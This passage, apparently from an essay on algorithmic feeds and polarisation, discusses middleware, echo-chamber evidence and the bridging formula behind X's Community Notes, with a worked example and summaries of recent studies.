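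People may also use these tools to narrow their own reading. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) describes an audit of Twitter with automated accounts, some of which followed the accounts Twitter suggested while others ignored the suggestions. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, the accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. These accounts followed a script, so the result is only weak evidence about human users. People may also reject a broader feed because they enjoy it less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants whose feeds included extra news from politically varied outlets reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.068 standard deviations.

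Supporters of middleware can reply that someone who picks a left-wing feed knows its politics and can leave, whereas users of a secretly tilted feed cannot make that choice. I think this is a good answer to the worry about an owner's power, because no single owner could push all of a country's readers in one direction if they used a thousand feeds with different leanings. But the reply does not answer Cass Sunstein's older worry that people who filter their own news will stop encountering other views.

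### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. A post that delights one party and enrages the other can do very well in an engagement ranking, but a bridging ranking would place it below a post that both parties found useful.

The best-known example is Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write notes, and others rate them helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X at first showed a note when a large enough majority approved of it. In February 2022 it switched to a formula that *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the system's original title, sets out:

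predicted rating = baseline + user term + note term + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline reflects how raters vote in general. The user term is high for people who call almost everything helpful, so their approval counts for less. The software works out the viewpoints, which are positions on a line, from who has agreed with whom, without any information about party. The product of the user's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. The note term measures the approval that shared viewpoints cannot explain, and X generally shows a note if this term is at least 0.40.

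Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.2 and every user term is zero.

| | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 1 | 91% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 63 | 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the smaller one, which matches the votes. For Note B, it predicts 0.7 for both groups. A majority rule requiring 84% approval would show only Note A, but the bridging rule shows only Note B. The real software also penalises large values, especially large note terms, so a note needs broader support than in this example.

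Outsiders can check this system far better than they can check X's feed. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that anyone can reproduce its decisions from public code and data.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after X switched to the new formula. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the switch, even though negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39% of the total. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher average scores, but they scored only 160 notes, so the difference could be due to chance. X's user base was also changing at the time, so the new formula may not have caused all of these results.

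Because notes need broad agreement, many never appear or appear too late. Bertani and colleagues cite research finding that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts would happen before a note appeared at 26 hours.

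Ranking a whole feed this way is a newer idea, and the evidence for it is modest. Stray and colleagues found that their five alternative rankings together reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only two had a clear effect on their own. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and outrage, and the other added news. Moving up the constructive posts alone had no clear effect, and neither did choosing political posts that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. These rankings were based on the text of posts rather than votes from people who disagree, so they did not test the Community Notes method.

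Bridging still involves a political choice, because somebody has to decide which disagreements count. A ranking built around Republicans and Democrats gives no separate weight to people who reject both. It also favours positions that both sides already accept, which puts a new or unpopular cause at a disadvantage even if it is right. In Community Notes, a correct note can fail because one side refuses to believe it.

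*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. The researchers refitted X's Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, allowing each rater two viewpoints instead of one. The first matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second viewpoint, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

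Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But suppose a note about a vaccine cites a health agency. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters approve of it equally, but people who distrust the agency reject it. X could publish the note over their objections or leave the post uncorrected, and the ratings cannot show which choice is fairer.
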